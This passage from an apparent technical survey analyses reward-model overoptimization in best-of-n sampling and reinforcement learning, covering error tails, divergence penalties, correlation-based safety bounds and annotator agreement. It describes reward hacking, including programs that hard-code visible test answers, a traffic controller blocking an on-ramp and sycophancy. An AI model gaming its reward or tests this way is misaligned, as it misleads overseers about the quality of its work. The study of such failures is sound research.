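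Their positive result requires light-tailed error that is independent of true quality. If quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This applies to a fixed proxy whose errors stay independent at every score, and training a reward model on finite data doesn't guarantee that independence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model where true quality is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that $M$ comparisons allow a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This limit holds at any KL divergence, and doubling it takes roughly the fourth power of the data.

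The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might allow real gains. They deliberately produced the failure by training a small language model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", while adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the outputs were full of the word, and proxy scores exceeded a billion.

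### The tails of real reward models

Whether this threatens real systems depends on the tails of their reward models' error distributions. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model also looked approximately normal, but it was unclear whether its scores for random strings did.

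Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, which best-of-n would need well over a million samples to reach. That policy would gain only 0.026 points of reward. The search therefore found no way to gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence, although a better search might have.

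Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found similar results when they scored answers to maths problems with six newer reward models. In 12 of 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, the upper tail of the scores for wrong answers was shorter than the lower tail. For one of the reward models, a skewed normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on the wrong-answer scores for 43% of the problems, while a Laplace curve passed for none.

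*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the word "tail" differently, so its report of tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts only seems to conflict with the account above. Its scores have a fixed maximum, and a "heavy" tail means that many answers score close to it.

All of these are tails of scores, but the theorems are about tails of errors. Light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely, because a huge error normally produces a huge score. They don't rule out the other ways quality can fall.

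### Error that depends on true quality

Kwa and colleagues doubt their own assumption that error is independent of quality, which they say "seems to be violated in practice". The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed error should not cause overoptimization if it is independent of quality. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had observed overoptimization. They think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, perhaps because policies that exploit errors acquire features that people dislike. They also allow that the earlier paper's reward models may have had heavier tails.

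Classical test theory makes a weaker assumption, that errors average zero at every level of quality, but this isn't enough to keep true quality from falling, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose true quality is standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other answers without error. The average quality of answers that score above a threshold is 0.74 at a threshold of 1 but only 0.32 at a threshold of 4, because excellent answers are much rarer than mediocre ones with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high thresholds as 0. It should be 1, because even among the mediocre answers the better ones need smaller errors to pass the threshold, but the recovery is slow. The squared correlation between proxy and quality is 0.27. If the two were jointly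 normal with the same squared correlation, average quality would keep rising with the threshold.

True quality can fall if the noisiest scores belong to the worst answers. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and their spread is largest at one level of quality, best-of-n converges on answers of that level, because the spread of an answer's error affects its chance of an extreme score more than its quality does. They simulated six proxies whose noise was largest for the worst answers, and in four of them quality clearly fell by $n=512$. The largest fall was 1.94 points, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, and it took quality below that of a randomly chosen answer. One of those four proxies still had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%.

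Yano and colleagues apply the same idea to problems where an answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose that scores are normal in both groups, with means $\mu_c$ for correct and $\mu_w$ for wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. In a large sample, the top score in each group is roughly its mean plus $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about $n = n^\star$, where

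$$\ln n^\star = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations tested, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For one small reward model on school maths, correct answers had a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 1.9, while wrong answers had a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 5.3. These values give an $n^\star$ of about 280.

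The formula probably exaggerates the danger. About 71% of individual problems met its two conditions, yet with the same reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at $n=32$ to 37.3% at $n=8{,}192$. Variance describes the whole distribution, and many real scores have short upper tails, so a large variance need not produce extreme winners. But on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7% over the same range.

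### One bad output in a thousand

A turning point can occur without heavy tails or noise that varies smoothly with quality. For example, true quality and error could be independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that reliability is 0.5. Replacing one output in 1,000 with one that has a proxy score of 10 and a true quality of −3 would then create a turning point. Such an output could be a program that passes the visible tests by hard-coding their answers.

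The bad outputs barely change the usual statistics. The means move to 0.01 for the score and −0.003 for quality, and the rest follows by averaging over the two groups:

$$\text{Var}(X) = 0.999\cdot 2 + 0.001\cdot 10^2 - 0.01^2 \approx 2.098$$

$$\text{Var}(Q) = 0.999\cdot 1 + 0.001\cdot 3^2 - 0.003^2 \approx 1.008$$

$$\text{Cov}(X,Q) = 0.999\cdot 1 - 0.001\cdot 30 + 0.00003 \approx 0.969$$

The squared correlation is $0.969^2/(2.098\times 1.008)$, or 0.44, down from 0.50.

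For best-of-n, a score of 10 is seven standard deviations above the ordinary average, so a bad output wins whenever the sample contains one. The sample contains none with probability $0.999^n$, and the winner then has the usual expected quality for normal error, $\sqrt{0.5}\,m_n$. Altogether,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = 0.999^n\cdot\sqrt{0.5}\;m_n \;-\; 3\,(1-0.999^n)$$

At $n=60$ this is $0.942\times 1.64 - 3\times 0.058$, or 1.37. At $n=600$ it is $0.549\times 2.19 - 3\times 0.451$, or −0.15. The table compares this proxy with a normal one that has the same correlation with true quality.

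Expected gain in true quality over the average answer:

| Proxy | n = 16 | n = 60 | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 600 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rare bad outputs | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 0.12 | −0.15 | −1.05 |
| Normal, same correlation | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 2.03 | 2.07 | 2.17 |

At $n=16$ the two proxies are equally good. With the flawed one, true quality peaks near $n=60$ and drops below its starting level at about $n=540$. The peak comes where the expected gain from one more candidate equals the expected loss. Near $n=60$, an extra candidate improves the ordinary winner by about 0.0045. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a bad output, which would lower quality from 1.64 to −3, so the average loss is 0.0046.

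A reliability study could easily miss the problem. A sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no bad outputs. And if new annotators and training runs would also give the bad outputs a 10, then 10 is their true score in test theory. In that case, the bad outputs slightly raise the reliability coefficient, from 0.50 to 0.52.

Reinforcement learning reaches the turning point far sooner with this proxy. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a 10 is no better than a 6 if either would be the highest in the sample. The ideal reinforcement learning solution also depends on the size of the score, through the factor $e^{bX}$. In the example, true quality peaks at 0.26 under reinforcement learning, at a KL divergence of 0.2, and at 1.37 under best-of-n, at a divergence of about 3.1. The turning point therefore depends on the optimization method as well as the proxy, and a KL budget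 that is safe for one method can be harmful for the other.

### Equal reliability, different turning points

A reliability coefficient is an average over common outputs, while optimization seeks out rare ones. Gui and colleagues make this exact for best-of-n. Let $u$ be an answer's rank by proxy score, as a share of all answers, and let $q(u)$ be the average true quality at that rank. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = \int_0^1 q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

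At $n=64$, about half of the weight $nu^{n-1}$ falls on the top 1% of answers. True quality under best-of-n can fall as $n$ grows only if the curve $q(u)$ falls somewhere, and a fault confined to the top share $\delta$ of answers has almost no effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. Even if quality rises up to the largest $n$ tested, it could therefore fall sharply at larger $n$, because a rare enough fault would barely change the results in the tested range.

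Their simulations used proxies whose correlation with true quality ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and raised $n$ to 512. At every correlation, true quality fell when the error was t-distributed with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but never when it was normal. Quality therefore fell under a proxy with t-distributed error and a squared correlation of 0.90, but kept rising under one with normal error and a squared correlation of 0.25. When quality did fall, a higher correlation changed when the decline began and made it milder.

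In another calculation, the size of the errors had almost no effect on the best $n$. Answers were equally likely to be right or wrong, and errors followed a t distribution. The best $n$ was 5 with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3, and about 23 with 5. With 3 degrees of freedom, tripling the errors cut reliability from about 0.08 to 0.01, but the best $n$ stayed at 11. Both proxies are very poor, so the result may not hold for good ones.

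The results for real reward models are more reassuring. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. With one of these reward models, accuracy was highest at $n=2$ and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at $n=32$. Three others lowered accuracy from the first step.

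Ordinary ranking accuracy also identified the combinations where limiting $n$ would help almost as well as examining the top scores directly (0.972 against 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Reward models with bad tails mostly ranked poorly overall, so average measures are more informative in practice than the theory requires. But with 32 answers per prompt, the test could hardly reveal a fault as rare as 1 in 1,000.

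### Capping scores and limiting n

Developers can respond by bounding the scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because no rare output can then receive an enormous reward. In the worked example, suppose every score above 3 counts as 3, which affects 1.7% of ordinary answers, and ties are broken at random. Bad outputs then make up only 5.6% of the answers tied for the top score, and best-of-n levels off at a quality of about 1.49, higher than its peak without the cap. In reinforcement learning, at the optimization pressure that was best without the cap, the cap reduces the share of bad outputs from 3.1% to 0.3%.

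The cap works for best-of-n because it creates ties. A sigmoid function, which squeezes scores smoothly into a fixed range, helps reinforcement learning but doesn't affect best-of-n because it keeps the scores in the same order. A cap can also remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true returns are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

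Limiting $n$ sacrifices little of the possible gain, because gains slow down early. In the example, best-of-16 achieves 86% of the highest possible gain with only a 1.6% risk of drawing a bad output. Choosing the limit well is harder. Gui and colleagues set it using answers of known correctness, and in the six problem cases accuracy on other prompts was 9.2 percentage points higher than with 32 answers. Yano and colleagues set it without such labels. They fit two normal curves to the scores as they arrive, treat the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers, and stop once $n$ passes the estimated $n^\star$. With a budget of 8,192 answers, this reduced sampling by 28% for one reward model with almost no change in accuracy. For another, it reduced sampling by 32% and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. But the method estimates the tails from the bulk of the scores, so it would give little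 warning of a rare fault that hasn't yet appeared in the sample.

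## Theory: how much optimization a known correlation guarantees to be safe

The correlation between a proxy and true quality limits how much damage a given amount of optimization can do. A developer can't tell from the correlation where quality will peak, because proxies with the same correlation can have very different turning points. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on the change in true quality that holds for every pattern of errors, including rare bad outputs. While the bound is above zero, the optimized policy is better than the base policy.

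### The bound and its proof

Let $r$ be the proxy's correlation with true quality over outputs from the base policy. Let $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_Q$ be the changes in average proxy score and average true quality from the base policy to the optimized one, each in standard deviations under the base policy. If $r$ is positive,

$$\Delta_Q \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_X-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

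Here $\omega$ is the factor by which optimization multiplies an output's probability, and $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, is the variance of $\omega$ over base-policy outputs. If the new policy can produce any output that the base policy can't, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

The proof is short. Rescale score and quality to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call them $x$ and $q$, and write $x = rq + e$. The residual $e$ has mean 0 and variance $1-2r^2+r^2 = 1-r^2$. By the Price equation, the change in the average of any fixed property of the outputs is its covariance with $\omega$, so

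$$\Delta_X = r\,\Delta_Q + \text{Cov}(\omega, e)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here are $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Substituting that product for the covariance and solving for $\Delta_Q$ gives the bound. The argument assumes only that the distributions have finite variances, not that they have a particular shape.

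Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimization that leaves a policy with lower true quality than the base policy. This is narrower than overoptimization, since a policy can be well past its peak true quality and still be better than the base policy.

### The penalty as a standard error

Maximizing the bound is the same as maximizing the average proxy score minus a penalty:

$$\text{average proxy score} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

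The weight $\lambda$ has the same form as the standard error of measurement, $\sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$, and equals it when $r^2$ equals the reliability $\rho$. This is an inference from the two definitions, not a result of Laidlaw and colleagues, and it holds only if the proxy's true score is true quality.

Otherwise the standard error is too small. The earlier hypothetical scores, for example, combine true quality (variance 1), a shared taste for length (variance 1) and random error (variance 0.5). Their standard error of measurement is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. But $r^2$ is only 0.4 because the taste for length also counts as error, so the bound requires a weight of $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22. A developer who used the standard error from a reliability study as the weight would set the penalty about 40% too low.

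### How far the guarantee reaches

For best-of-n, an answer whose proxy score ranks above a share $u$ of base-policy answers has $\omega = nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\omega^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, and subtracting 1 gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that this, like the KL formula, is an upper bound when the set of possible answers is finite. If proxy scores are normal, $\Delta_X$ is $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. True quality then can't fall below the base policy's as long as

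$$m_n^2 \;\ge\; (1-r^2)\,\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

At $r^2=0.5$ and $n=12$, the left side is 2.65 and the right side is 2.63. At $n=13$, the two sides are 2.78 and 2.88, so the guarantee holds only up to $n=12$.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal solution shifts a normal score distribution up by $b$ standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of $b^2/2$ and a chi-squared divergence of $e^{b^2}-1$. The condition for guaranteed safety then becomes $b^2 \ge (1-r^2)(e^{b^2}-1)$.

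| $r^2$ | Largest guaranteed n | KL divergence at that n | Largest guaranteed KL divergence in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 53 | 2.99 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 139 | 3.94 | 1.81 |

The bound allows reinforcement learning less than half the KL it allows best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves more probability onto the highest scores. If $r$ is below about 0.21, the bound doesn't cover even best-of-2. For large $n$, $m_n$ approaches $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. The left side of the condition therefore grows like $2\ln n$ and the right side like $(1-r^2)\,n/2$, so for any imperfect proxy the guarantee fails once $n$ is large enough.

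### What the worst case looks like

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

$$\Delta_Q \;\ge\; r\,\Delta_X-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_X^2}$$

A little algebra shows that this bound and the original one reach zero at the same point, so the table stays the same. Before that point, the new bound is higher. At $r^2=0.5$ and $n=3$, it guarantees a gain of 0.39 standard deviations of true quality, compared with 0.30 under the original bound and 0.60 predicted by the normal model. At $r^2=0.8$, the guaranteed gain is largest at $n=7$, where it is 0.78 and the normal model predicts 1.21.

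With the worst-case proxy for best-of-12 at $r^2=0.5$, answers scoring one standard deviation above average are about 1.1 standard deviations better than average, but those scoring two above are 0.8 worse than average. More than 2% of answers score that high, so a few hundred labelled answers would probably reveal the problem. The guarantee is very cautious because it uses only $r$, although a developer might learn more from the same labels.

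The previous section's example of rare bad outputs is a less contrived test of the guarantee. There, one output in 1,000 had a proxy score of 10 and a true quality of −3, and $r^2$ was 0.44. For best-of-n, the guarantee ends at $n=10$, but true quality peaks near $n=60$ and doesn't fall below its starting level until about $n=540$. With reinforcement learning, the guarantee ends at a KL divergence of 0.13, much closer to the peak at 0.2, and quality falls below its starting level at 0.9. A developer who stopped at 0.13 would gain 0.25 in true quality, out of a possible 0.26.

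The second term in the formula is zero when $\chi^2=\Delta_X^2$, which happens when $\omega$ is a linear function of the proxy score. True quality then rises by exactly $r\Delta_X$, whatever the errors look like. But because probabilities can't be negative, this kind of reweighting can raise the average score by only a third of a standard deviation if the worst answer scores three standard deviations below average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n leads to reward hacking when the reward model is imperfect and $n$ is large. It introduces an alternative, a cautious form of rejection sampling whose performance doesn't degrade as $n$ grows.

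### Chi-squared penalties and KL penalties

Developers usually penalize KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of $\omega$ over the new policy's outputs. Chi-squared divergence averages $\omega - 1$ instead. An output that the new policy makes 1,000 times more likely contributes 6.9 to the first average and 999 to the second.

This makes a large difference for rare outputs. The policy from the earlier example games a heavy-tailed proxy by producing, once in 1,000 attempts, outputs that the base policy produces once in a trillion. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, in general, within a chi-squared budget of $\varepsilon$, an output with base probability $\delta$ can rise to a probability of at most $\delta+\sqrt{\varepsilon\delta}$. With a budget of 0.02, the one-in-a-trillion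 outputs could appear no more than about once in seven million attempts. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the proxy score, also shows that $\Delta_X$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a policy can't reach a huge average score with almost no chi-squared divergence, although it can with almost no KL divergence.

A KL budget limits the harm from optimization if the error always lies within an interval of some width $M$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the average gap between proxy score and true quality then changes by at most $M\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. This bound is a tenth of $M$ at a KL divergence of 0.02. At 2, which best-of-20 already exceeds, it reaches $M$ and adds nothing, because the interval's width already limits the change to $M$.

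### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in four simulated control tasks and on a language model. In the traffic task, a program controls a few of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car parked permanently on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but trapped everyone behind it. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, and the glucose proxy prioritizes the price of insulin over the patient's health. In the gridworld, a robot can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for true quality.

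The table gives median true quality (higher is better) over five training runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. The last two columns are for penalties on the situations a policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties with and without counting the actions taken there, and the table gives whichever version scored higher.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | Chi-squared, actions only | KL, including situations | Chi-squared, including situations |
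|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions only | same as actions only |

In tasks with many steps, what the penalty measures matters more than which divergence it uses. A penalty on actions compares the policies' choices in each situation, but small differences in those choices can add up. For example, repeatedly giving slightly smaller insulin doses takes a patient to glucose levels that the base policy almost never reaches. The theorem therefore uses the joint distribution of situations and actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing actions alone can't give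 a comparable guarantee. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes one answer per prompt, but they differ for AI agents that take many actions.

For the language model, the chi-squared penalty had only a slightly better median than the KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81), but it worked over a wider range of weights. It beat the base policy at five of the tested weights, spanning a factor of 100, while the KL penalty did so at two. When GPT-4o-mini compared the tuned models' answers with the base policy's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of them had hacked the proxy even at the best weight.

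These results show that the penalties can work, but they are a weak test of the formula for $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the best weight required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The best chi-squared weight for the language model was about a thousandth of the proxy's standard deviation, whereas the formula gives about 0.7 standard deviations at $r^2=0.5$. The two aren't directly comparable, because the language-model code penalized $\chi^2$ rather than its square root. The runs with the two strongest penalties ended slightly below the base policy, at 16.22 and 16.13. An exact optimizer would have stayed close to the base policy and gained a little, so imperfect training probably caused the shortfall.

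Liu and colleagues also trained policies against their exact worst case and compared them with reruns of the original method. Their policies did better in the worst case, as intended, but results on the true reward were mixed. Their basic method scored higher than the original on pandemic and glucose but lower on traffic, the gridworld and the language model (16.32 against 16.51, with the base policy at 15.97). In the pandemic task, the original method scored −12.84, below the base policy's −12.01.

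Practice departs from theory partly because the programs have to estimate the divergence. In the control tasks, the estimate came from a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that the original version of this network was trained too little, and that the resulting policies sometimes entered situations the base policy never visited, where the theorem doesn't apply. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues had also discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating $\chi^2$, even though the penalty is meant to catch extreme values.

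### Finding the correlation

The guarantee depends on an accurate value of $r$, and calculating $r$ requires knowing the true quality. Guessing $r$ instead is risky. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $r$ in their method in the gridworld. Values from 0.2 to 0.6 produced policies with true quality between 6.65 and 8.24, better than the base policy's 5.96. All the others gave 1.02 or less, including 0.1, which imposes the strongest penalty and so should have been the safest.

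They suggest labelling a sample of base-policy outputs with their true quality, calculating a confidence interval for $r$ and using its lower end. If 200 labelled answers give an $r^2$ of 0.8, the lower end of a 95% interval is an $r^2$ of about 0.74, which cuts the permitted $n$ from 53 to about 36.

If annotators supply the labels, their random errors make the estimate of $r$ too low. With a true $r^2$ of 0.8 and a label reliability of 0.4, the measured $r^2$ would be 0.32, and the permitted $n$ would drop from 53 to 6. The lower limit is safe, but it rules out some optimization that would also be safe. A bias that the annotators share with the reward model is more dangerous because it makes $r$ look higher than it is.

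Like reliability, the correlation can look too high when the sample mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose half the variance in both scores and quality lies between prompts, where the proxy correlates perfectly with quality, and the squared correlation within prompts is 0.5. The squared correlation over all answers is then 0.73. Using 0.73 instead of 0.5 for best-of-n would permit $n=33$ instead of $n=12$.

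The distinction between within-situation and overall correlation also affects whether the theorem can guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In these cases, the policy has a real choice in only one situation, between two actions that the proxy ranks correctly. The correlation within that situation is therefore perfect, but mismatches between situations lower the overall correlation. Calculating the bound within that situation alone would guarantee an improvement. For chatbots, the within-prompt correlation is therefore safer and more useful than the overall correlation.

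Rare catastrophes are harder to handle because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose quality and error are normally distributed for ordinary outputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, but one output in 10,000 has a proxy score of 5 and a true quality of −1,500 (for example, a program that wipes the user's files). A sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing none of these, so the developer would estimate $r^2$ at about 0.5 and allow best-of-12, which would lower average quality by about 0.5. The theorem still holds, because the true $r$ is about 0.01 and the theorem allows no optimization at that value, but the developer can't tell this from the sample.

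Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose labelling outputs from a policy already optimized against the proxy, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs, and using the labels to correct the proxy before the final round of optimization. In their simplified model, a small share of the base policy's outputs are bad ones that the proxy overrates, and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. With 100 kinds of bad output that together make up one output in 1,000, their theorem implies that about 1,500 such labels would very probably correct all of them. Even 70,000 labels on ordinary base-policy outputs would very probably leave a dozen or more uncorrected, enough to dominate the policy's outputs under strong optimization. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), labelling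 the optimized policy's outputs reduced reward hacking, while labelling the base policy's outputs didn't. The method assumes that the proxy isn't too far from true quality at the start, which developers typically can't verify. Correcting the proxy also changes $r$, whereas the theorem takes the proxy as given. Aouad and colleagues note that analyses of this kind leave out how the amount of preference data affects what optimization can achieve.

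## Annotation studies: how reliable human preference labels are

Developers need human judgments to train most reward models and to estimate how well those models' scores correlate with true quality. Researchers usually report the noise in these judgments as agreement, which is how often two people comparing the same pair of AI outputs prefer the same one. Published agreement rates range from a little above chance to almost perfect. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers chose the pairs and processed the answers.

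### How often people agree

The first general-purpose preference datasets, HH-RLHF (2022) and Open Assistant (2023), relied on crowd workers or volunteers with few quality checks, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025).

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The comparisons were hard because the researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts.

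Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, had three annotators, who all held or were studying for doctorates, rank sets of two, three or four similar reports. The annotators' initial agreement was 63%, and it rose to about 85% after they discussed their differences. The researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. The 63% isn't directly comparable with the 71.4%, since two people are less likely to agree on the order of four reports than on the better of two. The 85% is weak evidence about reliability, because annotators who have discussed a case no longer make independent errors.

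Designers agree much less. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare images from four image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of image pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 4–1 split, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of designers agree, and in a 3–2 split, 4 do. On average, two designers therefore agreed 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

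At the other end of the range, *TaP* (2025) reports human agreement of nearly 80% on pairs of answers to 300 prompts, with the two answers in each pair coming from different language models. Agreement rates depend on the pairs being compared as well as on the annotators.

### Kappa, filtering and retests

Raw agreement includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if each person gave answers at random but in their usual proportions:

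$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more than two raters. When the two answers appear in random order, each position wins about half the time, so the chance agreement $p_e$ is about 0.5 and kappa is about $2p_o-1$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428.

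Kappa can mislead when almost all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 comparisons, yet kappa was 0.000. This happens if one annotator gives the same answer 200 times and the other gives a different answer once, because chance agreement is then also 99.5%. On another question in the same study, agreement was 99.25% and kappa was 0.985, which requires the answers to be about evenly divided.

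Filtering the data before computing kappa causes a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", kept the three that agreed most, and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. They then computed a kappa of 0.890, weighted so that large disagreements count more. If annotators had only chosen which response was better, at least three of any five would agree, so keeping the three that agreed most could produce perfect agreement from coin flips. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high kappa. For the helpfulness ratings in an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control.

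Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, later checked how consistent the released *HelpSteer3-Preference* annotations look. They held out one annotator at a time and counted only cases where the others all preferred the same answer. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96% of the time when the others' preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger. By the same measure, one of the experts who judged research reports would agree with the other two about 80% of the time.

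Test–retest consistency measures how often people express the same preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With 75 comparisons, the overall figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. It may also understate consistency, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change.

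Retesting annotators shows how consistent each one is, but not how much they differ from each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle ordered scales and missing ratings. Each annotator seems to have had a fairly stable idea of similarity that the others didn't share.

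### From agreement to reliability

In the normal model, Baker's formula for how often two noisy measurements agree also works in reverse. For two equally reliable raters whose impressions have independent errors, it gives

$$\rho = \sin\left(\pi\left(p_o-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

An agreement of 71.4% corresponds to a reliability $\rho$ of 0.62. This is higher than the kappa of 0.428 because $\rho$ describes the raters' underlying impressions, while kappa describes only their choices, which don't show how strongly each rater felt. For the designers, 57.6% agreement gives a reliability of 0.24.

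The designers' votes also allow a rough check of the model. With a reliability of 0.24, it predicts unanimous votes on 17.4% of pairs, 4–1 splits on 35.8% and 3–2 splits on 46.8%. All three are within half a percentage point of the observed shares. The model could have failed this test, but the test is weak because other distributions would give similar numbers.

The Spearman–Brown formula, $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, then gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

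| Material | Agreement | One rater | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (*TaP*) | nearly 80% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Graphic designs (Zhu and colleagues) | 57.6% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

For research reports, the second and third raters together add 0.21 to reliability, and the fourth and fifth add only 0.06. The combined ratings of five designers are about as reliable as one expert's ratings of reports.

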